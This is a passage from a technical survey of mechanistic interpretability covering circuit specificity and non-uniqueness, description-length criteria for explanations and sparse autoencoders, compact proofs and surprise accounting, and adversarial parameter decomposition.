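Treating the entire network as the circuit meets the collective necessity criterion, but comparing the harm from ablation across tasks can rule out this trivial explanation. If a circuit explains how a model adds numbers, ablating it should harm addition more than a task such as answering science questions, whereas ablating the entire network destroys performance on every task.

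A circuit that passes this test may still be one of several that explain the behaviour equally well. A part that is necessary in one of these circuits may be missing from another.

### The specificity gap

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five language models with about two to four billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

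For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consists of the parts kept in at least half of the examples. They used two ranking methods, EAP-IG, which is attribution patching with averaged gradients, and RelP, which computes the gradients by different rules. The parts were either attention heads and MLP layers, of which each model has between 234 and 1,188 in total, or MLP neurons, of which each model has at least 229,376.

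Their necessity score compares zero-ablating the circuit with zero-ablating a random control, which comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of parts of each type:

necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points of accuracy that task A loses when the researchers ablate task B's circuit. Then

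specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

They also measured reuse, the share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Parts | Ranking method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
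| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were far more specific to their task, but they overlapped little from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

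A method that always returned the whole model would have a reuse of 100% and a specificity gap of zero, so reuse alone does not protect against trivial explanations. The specificity gap protects against them only if the whole model is used as the circuit for every task. Suppose the model has 100% accuracy on each of two tasks when intact and 0% when fully ablated.

| What is ablated | Points lost on task A | Points lost on task B |
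|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 80 | 10 |
| B's circuit | 10 | 80 |
| Whole model | 100 | 100 |

The gap for A is 80 − 10 = 70. If a developer submits the whole model as A's circuit and leaves B's circuit unchanged, the gap for A rises to 100 − 10 = 90. Only the gap for B reveals the problem, by falling to 80 − 100 = −20. It is safer to compare how much ablating A's circuit harms A with how much it harms B. The difference is 70 for the original circuit and 0 for the whole model. Neither method detects parts of a circuit that do nothing, because ablating them harms no task.

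### Padding or shared machinery

The gap for heads and MLP layers is low in Gemma-2-2B because a circuit within the 10% limit can still include nearly all the MLP layers. The limit allows 24 of the model's 234 components, and the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the 26 MLP layers. Since only two MLP layers are left, no control drawn from outside the circuit can have the same mix of components. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects are identical.

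One reading is that such circuits include parts their tasks don't need. Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task, then ablated these sets separately. Ablating the exclusive parts usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own, even though these parts should be the most informative. For three of the six tasks, ablating them had little more effect than ablating a random control. The researchers suspect that some of these parts are noise from the ranking method. Addition was the exception, as its exclusive parts accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

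The other explanation is that the tasks use some of the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP layers. These layers may store knowledge or turn words into a form that later layers can use, which any task would require. Two of the three shared attention heads attended to the tokens that mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in the indirect object task. If components like these contribute to the computation, a complete account of addition has to include them, and requiring specificity would wrongly exclude them.

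The neuron results suggest a third possibility, that two tasks use different neurons in the same MLP layer. The layer would then look shared only because the unit of analysis is too coarse. This would explain much of the difference between 0.7 and 29.4 points, but circuit size may also explain some of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the EAP-IG neuron circuits contained about 1% of the neurons on average. Across the models, the gap for neurons fell to 18.1 points when the researchers kept the top 30% of neurons for each example.

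A low gap is therefore a poor reason to remove a part from an explanation, though it does cast doubt on whether the circuit explains what is specific to the task, which is usually what people want to know.

Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect object task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test with learned features in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples also did no harm, but ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from sentence to sentence. A single list of components for the whole task would therefore omit the ones that determine the answer.

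Changing the ranking method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. At the level of heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

A group of parts can also be specific to a task but unrelated to the question being asked. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) started from a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. A large Qwen model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but with 18 selected neurons removed it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group are needed, and studied groups of 12 in smaller models.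 A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

In the first study, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zero-ablating random neurons had no effect. The same 12 neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones, so they passed the usual checks.

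Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question was. Zero ablation had removed a constant that the model relies on, much like the position signal in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer. There was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or Stockholm, and comparing them against random neurons couldn't reveal this.

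The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they take when the model is asked only who the main character is, and checked whether the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons flipped the answer | Neurons in the smallest subset that flipped it | Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each sufficed |
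|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected neurons had much weaker effects on other questions, so these groups were specific, unlike the capital group. But the full group was never necessary, and in 17 of 28 cases two subsets with no neurons in common were each sufficient.

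Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and for 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic predicts such a pattern. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons flip the answer, so there are three disjoint groups. If the margin is 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how far the margin must fall to flip the answer, even when the neurons work the same way.

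These experiments show which changes are enough to flip an answer, but not which neurons produce "Scar" in an ordinary run. They also cover only the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, mostly for their individual effects, so the rest of the network may contain other groups that can flip the answer.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network

Researchers need a much smaller network to count every explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle determine a single value for it. Their main example was a small multi-layer perceptron that computes XOR.

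They tried both common ways to explain a network. The first is to find a circuit and then work out what its neurons compute. The network had 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each that were consistent with the circuit's activity, which makes about 45,500 explanations of a network that computes a single logical operation. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for the neurons that carry out its steps, using causal abstraction to test the match. This gave 159 mappings that were both perfect and minimal.

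Minimality therefore doesn't single out one explanation, because all 159 mappings satisfy it. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Training a network on several tasks or on images of digits did not remove the ambiguity.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, but less reassuring when someone claims to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, since another explanation that fits the same tests may make different predictions on new inputs. They also consider stricter criteria for those who think uniqueness is essential to understanding.

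Another reply is that tiny networks may be unusual. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in pretrained language models, mainly GPT-2.

### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that still do the task when everything else is set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for each edge in the first circuit. On the indirect object task, this produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5.1% and 11.0%.

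They attribute this to the many small contributions that a large network adds together. Many different selections of these contributions have nearly the same total, and the model's choice stays the same as long as the total has the same sign. In the earlier example of 100 parts that each add 0.03 to the logit difference, any 50 parts are enough to produce the right name, and so are the other 50.

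These circuits are not independent backups, unlike the two identical chains in the earlier example. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is turned off.

There is good evidence for a shared core. In 20 runs with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and 11 edges appeared in all 20. That is far more than chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues emphasise how small the number is. If each run had picked about 930 edges at random from the roughly 32,000 available, the expected number in all 20 would be practically zero. With only those 11 edges kept, the model also chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

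Three of the 11 edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP layer and a late-layer attention head to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so Chen and colleagues conclude that none is indispensable. But removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%. Each edge therefore passes Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which allows the analyst to remove another part first.

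Wang and colleagues classed the head on this path as a negative name mover, which is surprising in a circuit that gets the answer right. A likely explanation is that the three edges supply what the head writes but not the signals that determine its attention, so it attends to every word equally. It then lowers a name's score each time the name appears, so the repeated name loses twice as much. The full model probably doesn't get the right answer this way, since there the same head lowers the right name's score.

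Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that avoid all three edges. They found none that worked well on the whole task, but they found some that worked well when every sentence put the names in the same order. A fixed order makes the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by outputting the first name without detecting which one is repeated.

The overlap between circuits also depends on the search objective. When edge pruning had to match the model's full output distribution, the least similar pair of circuits for the indirect object task overlapped by 34%. When it only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. A search that rewards only right answers can return any set of parts that produces them, whether or not the model uses those parts together. The low overlaps are therefore strong evidence that accuracy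 on a task doesn't determine a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 has many separate mechanisms for one task.

### When different circuits share a mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. Each model received a random sequence in which the first few tokens were later repeated, and had to predict the next token by copying it from the earlier occurrence. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

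In the largest model, the edge overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different bands and only 0.39 between two runs on the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from the search and the sample of sequences, although the low overlap between bands made the circuits seem specialised.

The more telling test concerned the edges that appeared in only one condition. The researchers added these to the core of edges found in all five conditions and measured

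transfer efficiency = average accuracy gained on the other conditions / accuracy gained on the edges' own condition

This ratio was between 81% and 97%. It would be far below 100% if edges found with rare tokens did something special for rare tokens. The core alone was often inadequate, reaching only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. But edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model except the smallest. When the researchers swapped the internal state of a run on one band with that of a run on another, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in those same four models.

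To check that their test could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token in the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to answer from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for the table. In those six, transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the parts found for one rule did not help with the other.

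This is the best available method for deciding whether two circuits give the same explanation. It also suggests that the circuits differ because several routes can each carry a signal, so ACDC can remove any one of them with little effect, and small differences in the data decide which one it keeps. A replication on subject–verb agreement, with fewer tests, supported the main finding. The researchers regard their results as evidence that the ambiguity found by Méloux and colleagues persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

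A practical remedy is to keep only the edges that most runs select. This removes unnecessary edges that vary from run to run but, like Anani and colleagues' certificates, can't remove those that the search selects every time.

### Needed in one circuit, absent from another

If several minimal circuits explain a behaviour, a claim that a part is necessary is incomplete unless it specifies the circuit. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, one subset-minimal circuit consists of v2 and v4, and another contains only v1. The first circuit needs v2, but the network does not need v2 to produce its output, because the second circuit works without it.

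A stronger claim is that every faithful circuit contains the part. A single faithful circuit without the part would refute this. Researchers can look for one by forbidding the part and running the search again, as Chen and colleagues did with their three edges. Finding none only weakly supports the claim, because no practical search covers all the circuits.

But requiring this of every part would be too strict, because no part of the model with two identical chains would qualify. That model fails only if it loses a part from each chain, just as GPT-2 fails if it loses any two of the three edges. Claims about such sets of parts concern the full model, so they remain true however many minimal circuits there are.

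Deleting a circuit may not remove a dangerous ability from a model, even if the circuit needs every one of its parts, because another circuit may also support the ability. After the deletion, the developer should test the whole remaining model on varied inputs, then search it for another circuit that can do the same thing.

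## Description length as a penalty on explanations

When several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, researchers often prefer the one with the fewest parts. But parts differ greatly in size, so a short list can hide a lot of unexplained computation. Description length measures the size of an explanation in bits instead. The minimum description length principle, which statisticians use to choose between models of the same data, adds two costs:

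total cost = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

Picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. The description length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to correct its errors. In principle, this total penalizes both omissions and padding. A circuit that omits important parts is short but needs many corrections, while a padded circuit takes longer to state and needs just as many corrections as it would without the padding. But if researchers are careless in counting the bits needed to state the circuit, the whole model gets the lowest total.

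### Names and contents

Suppose a network has 1,000 parts and a circuit contains 50 of them. There are C(1000, 50) ways to choose 50 parts from 1,000, so naming the right ones takes log₂ C(1000, 50), or about 282 bits. There is only one way to choose all 1,000, so naming them takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The whole model also needs no corrections, so its total description length is zero. A heavily padded circuit of 950 parts takes the same 282 bits as a circuit of 50, because a list of the 50 omitted parts identifies it.

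The mistake is to charge for the names of the parts but not for what the parts do. If describing one part takes 100 bits, the costs before corrections are:

| Explanation | Names | Contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parts | 282 bits | 5,000 bits | 5,282 bits |
| All 1,000 parts | 0 bits | 100,000 bits | 100,000 bits |

Adding an idle part to the 50-part circuit now raises the total by about 104 bits, with no saving to offset it. The total also penalises two parts that cancel each other out, which pass minimality tests that remove one part at a time. Leaving out both saves about 208 bits without changing the behaviour. A mechanism spread over many similar parts can still have a short description, because one description can cover all of them, whereas a limit on the number of parts treats similar and dissimilar parts alike.

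The whole model can still have the shorter total description because it needs no corrections. This happens when correcting the 50-part circuit takes more than 94,718 bits. If corrections average 0.1 bits per sentence, a dataset of more than about 947,000 sentences is enough. Researchers can avoid this by fixing a tolerance for errors and choosing the shortest explanation within it, but then they must justify the tolerance, just as they must justify the thresholds in automated searches.

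### Sparse autoencoders as codes

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of features, and researchers usually train them to use as few features at a time as possible. The sparsest solution is a trivial explanation, a dictionary with a separate feature for every input.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as a better target than sparsity. They imagine a sender who transmits the active features and their strengths to a recipient, who rebuilds the activity from a dictionary of feature directions. The number of bits per token is at most roughly

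L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. With B = 7, the formula gives these results for GPT-2:

| Code | Active features | Features in the dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activity | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
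| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Sparsity alone favours the last code, which is a lookup table, whereas description length favours the ordinary autoencoder. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the lookup table, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, and the formula adds them. With the corrected figure, the lookup table is only 43% longer than the autoencoder's code, not ten times as long. The comparison is also slightly unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing.

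The two measures also give different results for feature splitting, in which an autoencoder replaces general features with more specific ones. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. An autoencoder can have one feature for each concept, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-feature version is sparser because it never has two features active at once. But if the code is as efficient as the probabilities allow, two features take 0.938 bits per input and three take 0.954. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-feature version takes 0.685 bits, so splitting shortens the description.

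In an experiment on the MNIST digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities to the same mean squared error, 0.0150. They rounded each active feature's strength to about 5 bits, which changed the error by only about 0.0001, and calculated the description lengths. The autoencoder with the shortest description length had features that looked like pen strokes, which many digits can share. Wider, sparser autoencoders had features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, and narrower, denser ones had small fragments. This fits the idea that shorter descriptions favor better explanations, but the researchers judged the features by eye, on a dataset far simpler than a language model's activity.

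The formula leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the dictionary's length is fixed, while the total length of the messages grows with the amount of data. Leaving it out is reasonable for the GPT-2 autoencoder, whose dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a lookup table's dictionary grows with the data, since every new text needs new entries, each as long as the activity it replaces. Including the dictionary would therefore rule out the lookup table much more decisively than the formula does.

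### Short codes that mix concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) later found in *Sparse but Wrong* that a short, accurate code can still have the wrong features. They generated artificial data from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder trained with a limit of five active features had an error of 2.73, while one given the true features and the same limit had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder did better by blending features that tend to occur together, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have meant rejecting the correct one.

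Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the description-length method of Ayonrinde and colleagues requires all the candidates to have nearly the same error. Changing the number of active features changes the error, so the method can't determine how many features should be active in a dictionary of a given size.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain how blending concepts helps an autoencoder stay sparse. When two concepts occur together, as some often do, separate features for them count as two active features, while a combined feature counts as one. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that whenever the best autoencoder at a given sparsity blends concepts, an unblended one needs more active features to be as accurate. They count active features, not bits, but the same thing can happen with bits. In the example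 of A and B, the shortest code gave the combination its own feature when the two concepts usually occurred together.

They recommend measuring separately how much features blend concepts, but nobody knows a language model's true concepts. They therefore checked whether nine existing measures of feature quality at least changed in the direction their theory predicts. On one set of autoencoders for a Gemma model, a popular score that uses a language model as judge changed in the opposite direction in 89% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the score than it seems, because the theory concerns the best possible autoencoders, and trained ones may be much worse.

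### Proofs that use structure

A formal proof about a network can also serve as an explanation, and its length is easier to measure. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, which copies what it attends to. It attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one.

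The researchers wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and proved that the guarantee is valid for any network of this design. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations its program performs.

Two of the possible proofs require no understanding of the network. One guarantees an accuracy of at least 0% and takes no work. The other runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which gives the exact accuracy at enormous length. This brute-force proof is the counterpart of the whole-model explanation, since it uses every weight but none of the structure. Shorter proofs have to use some structure:

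| What the proof checks | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Combinations of two numbers, assuming the worst about the rest | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The second proof works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simpler inputs guarantee a correct answer on the full input. The last column counts the quantities in each proof that must be filled in by observation. For brute force, that is one score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 2²⁴ inputs.

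Understanding the network also strengthens a proof's guarantee at the same length. Some of the network's internal quantities barely vary, so the third proof separates their average from the small variation around it. Without that step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

The main obstacle is noise, because a proof has to assume that everything it leaves unexplained takes the most harmful value possible, which amounts to the harshest form of ablation. The head's attention scores follow one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. Yet when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices that produce the scores, the worst-case combined error was far larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. A network can therefore have a simple mechanism but no known short proof that it works. The researchers also found no way to shorten the part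 of the proof about copying, and they say their proofs led to no new qualitative insights.

### Surprise accounting

Compact proofs give two scores in different units, so they don't determine whether a guarantee of 95.3% is worth 16 times as many operations as one of 70.2%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that work, measures both length and accuracy in bits. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, Hilton (2024) proposes the formula

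total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences specified in the explanation, or equivalently its free parameters. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if everything else were random.

Hilton's example is a logic circuit with two halves that each read the same eight inputs. Each half contains seven AND or OR gates, some with NOT gates on their inputs, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

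| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

With no explanation, each output is assumed to have a 50% chance of being TRUE, so 256 TRUE outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each pair of corresponding positions, and hardly lowers the total. Describing the pairs of AND and OR gates takes seven more bits. Together, the two patterns show that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, so one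 half is always TRUE and the final output is too.

Hilton doesn't give a figure for the explanation that lists every gate, but the same counting method gives 45 bits. The circuit has 15 gates that could each be AND or OR and 30 places where a NOT gate could be, and each takes one bit to specify. If computation isn't counted, the outputs then add no surprise. This total is higher than the real explanation's 23 bits but much lower than the totals for the two partial explanations. A true insight gets little credit under surprise accounting until it explains most of the behaviour.

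ARC also considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if the network has memorised a set of facts and no other explanation has a lower total. This seems right, since a penalty on length should not require an explanation to include patterns that the network lacks.

Unlike a proof, this kind of explanation treats interactions as random unless someone has pointed them out, and researchers revise it when they discover more structure. ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks because they must account for every possible interaction. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven guarantees were. But an estimate can be badly wrong if someone has deliberately hidden structure in a network, so the approach depends on a thorough search for structure. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research,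 the team has since moved on to theory about simpler networks with random weights. The team conjectures that an algorithm that exploits a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

### Wiring, parts and interpretation

A short description of behaviour may omit the mechanism. "The output is always TRUE" describes the behaviour of Hilton's circuit perfectly in a few bits without mentioning any gates. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) excludes such descriptions by requiring an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each part does, within a tolerance. For example, describing a part as "a mathematical function" is accurate but too vague to meet this requirement.

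Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. They define the compositional description length as

bits for the wiring + bits for the contents of every part + bits for the method that translates parts into human terms

They prove that the shortest description of the explanation can't be longer than the combined descriptions of the model's wiring, its parts and the translation method. Those three together already describe the explanation, because anyone who has them can rebuild the model from its wiring and parts, then apply the translation method to produce the explanation.

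In one worked example, a small classifier takes 64 inputs and produces four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each parameter adds 8 bits to the description length, and each box or wire in the diagram adds 16.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes, with a shared signal used for both animals and colours | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
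| Separate paths for animals and colours | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The single box is the trivial explanation "this part does it", which a count of parts would rate as the best possible. Here it is the most expensive, because the box contains 256 parameters and each has to be described. (The same reasoning motivates attempts to decompose a network's weights into simpler components.)

The totals in this example leave out the bits needed to translate parts into human terms, which depend on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues accept that a more compact model can have parts that are harder to interpret. Such a model lowers the explanation's total only if it saves at least as many bits as the harder translation adds. They show that this condition always holds if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to interpret, but designing such a code requires knowing which models those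 are. The total is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering it doesn't necessarily shorten that explanation.

### The choice of language

All these totals depend on the language the explanation is written in. Gauderis and colleagues say that their constants matter less than which decomposition is shorter, but changing the constants can also change which one is shorter. If each box or wire took 100 bits instead of 16, the single box would take 2,348 bits and the separate paths 2,500. The single box, which is the trivial explanation, is shorter whenever each box or wire takes more than about 75 bits.

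Other changes of language leave the order alone. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) measures autoencoders by counting every code they could send, with W features, at most k of them active, and q bits for each strength:

log₂ Σᵢ C(W, i) × (2^q − 1)^i, for i from 0 to k

This formula gives about 1,100 bits for the GPT-2 autoencoder, compared with 1,405 under the earlier formula, which includes the bits needed to list the active features in a particular order. The autoencoder still gives the shortest of the three codes.

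Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could easily exceed the 352-bit difference between the best and worst decompositions of the classifier. A claim that one explanation is shorter is therefore more convincing if it holds under several reasonable languages, or if the researchers chose the language before they saw the results.

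### Simplicity among other virtues

Philosophers of science have long treated simplicity as only one of the qualities of a good explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this view to neural networks. They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also list other virtues, such as accuracy, the ability to unify separate observations, and fruitfulness (success on new data).

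They use these virtues to judge what they call the straightforward explanation, a record of every step in the network's computation on a given input. They count it as valid because it is accurate, precise and testable, and it follows the real chain of causes. It fails on simplicity because it doesn't compress the weights at all. It also treats every input separately and predicts nothing new, so it would be a poor explanation even if its length didn't matter.

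They also want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as a condition on

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit increases this quantity, which is essentially the two-part cost from the start of this section with its sign reversed. The condition therefore resembles local minimality for circuits. It excludes padding that one small edit could remove, but a completely different explanation might still be much shorter.

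The framework doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against simplicity, and leaves that choice to researchers, depending on their purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly because such proofs reward both, but they consider how best to measure simplicity in interpretability an open question.

### Costs left out of the count

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, which is whatever the reader already knows. If that includes the network's weights, the whole-model explanation, "the network does what its weights make it do", takes only a few bits and needs no corrections.

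A shared dictionary can also make a trivial explanation look short. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the sender and recipient have agreed on the autoencoder's parameters in advance, so the parameters don't count toward a message's length. This is reasonable for studying compression, but if a dictionary entry can be anything, someone could define one as "everything GPT-2 small does on this task" and then refer to it with a single bit.

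*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) closes part of the loophole with a training objective that penalizes errors, the strengths of the active features, and each feature that the dictionary uses at all. The last penalty is based on the feature's greatest strength on any input, and it means an autoencoder can't add features without being penalized. But it doesn't depend on what a feature means, so it can be the same for a feature that takes a page to explain as for one that takes a word.

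To keep short explanations readable, Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately and add the meanings together. Without some such condition, the shortest explanation could resemble a compressed computer file, which contains all the original information but can't be read until someone unpacks it.

An auditor who uses description length should decide in advance what counts as background knowledge. The description length could exclude general facts about language and the type of network, but would include everything learned from the particular model, including its weights and any dictionary trained on it. The auditor could then give the explanation to someone who has only that background knowledge and ask them to predict what the model does on new inputs and after specific ablations. If they also need the weights to answer, the explanation is incomplete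 and its measured length is too low.

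## Parameter decomposition tested by adversarial ablation

Circuit searches select from parts of a network that researchers have already defined. Parameter decomposition instead looks for the parts in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It aims to write the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter on any given input. Researchers train the components and test them by ablation, and in the latest version an adversary chooses the ablations.

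### From attributions to an adversary

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Its example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store it may be spread across many neurons and layers, but together they form a single direction in the space of all possible weights. Removing that direction should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

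APD worked on three toy networks, but each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the user had to guess in advance how many components an input needs. APD also used gradients to estimate each component's importance, and these estimates can be badly wrong.

To avoid these problems, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used much smaller components, trained a second network to predict which ones matter, and checked the predictions with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added the adversary and used the new method, VPD ("adVersarial Parameter Decomposition"), to decompose a small language model.

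VPD has four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few components as possible are important on any one input.
- Every subset of the components that includes the important ones is enough to reproduce the output.
- Each component is simple.

The third requirement is much stricter than an ordinary sufficiency test, which ablates the entire complement at once. Under VPD, removing any portion of the complement, including partially removing a component, must also preserve the output.

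### Causal importance and masks

VPD splits each weight matrix into subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, which responds to one direction in the incoming signal and writes to one direction in the outgoing signal. At every token position, the second network gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The test multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

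where r can be any number from 0 to 1, so the mask lies between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays intact. If g is 0, the test may remove all of it, some of it or none. If g is 0.6, the test may remove at most 40%. A decomposition passes if every permitted combination of masks leaves the model's output about the same, as measured by KL divergence.

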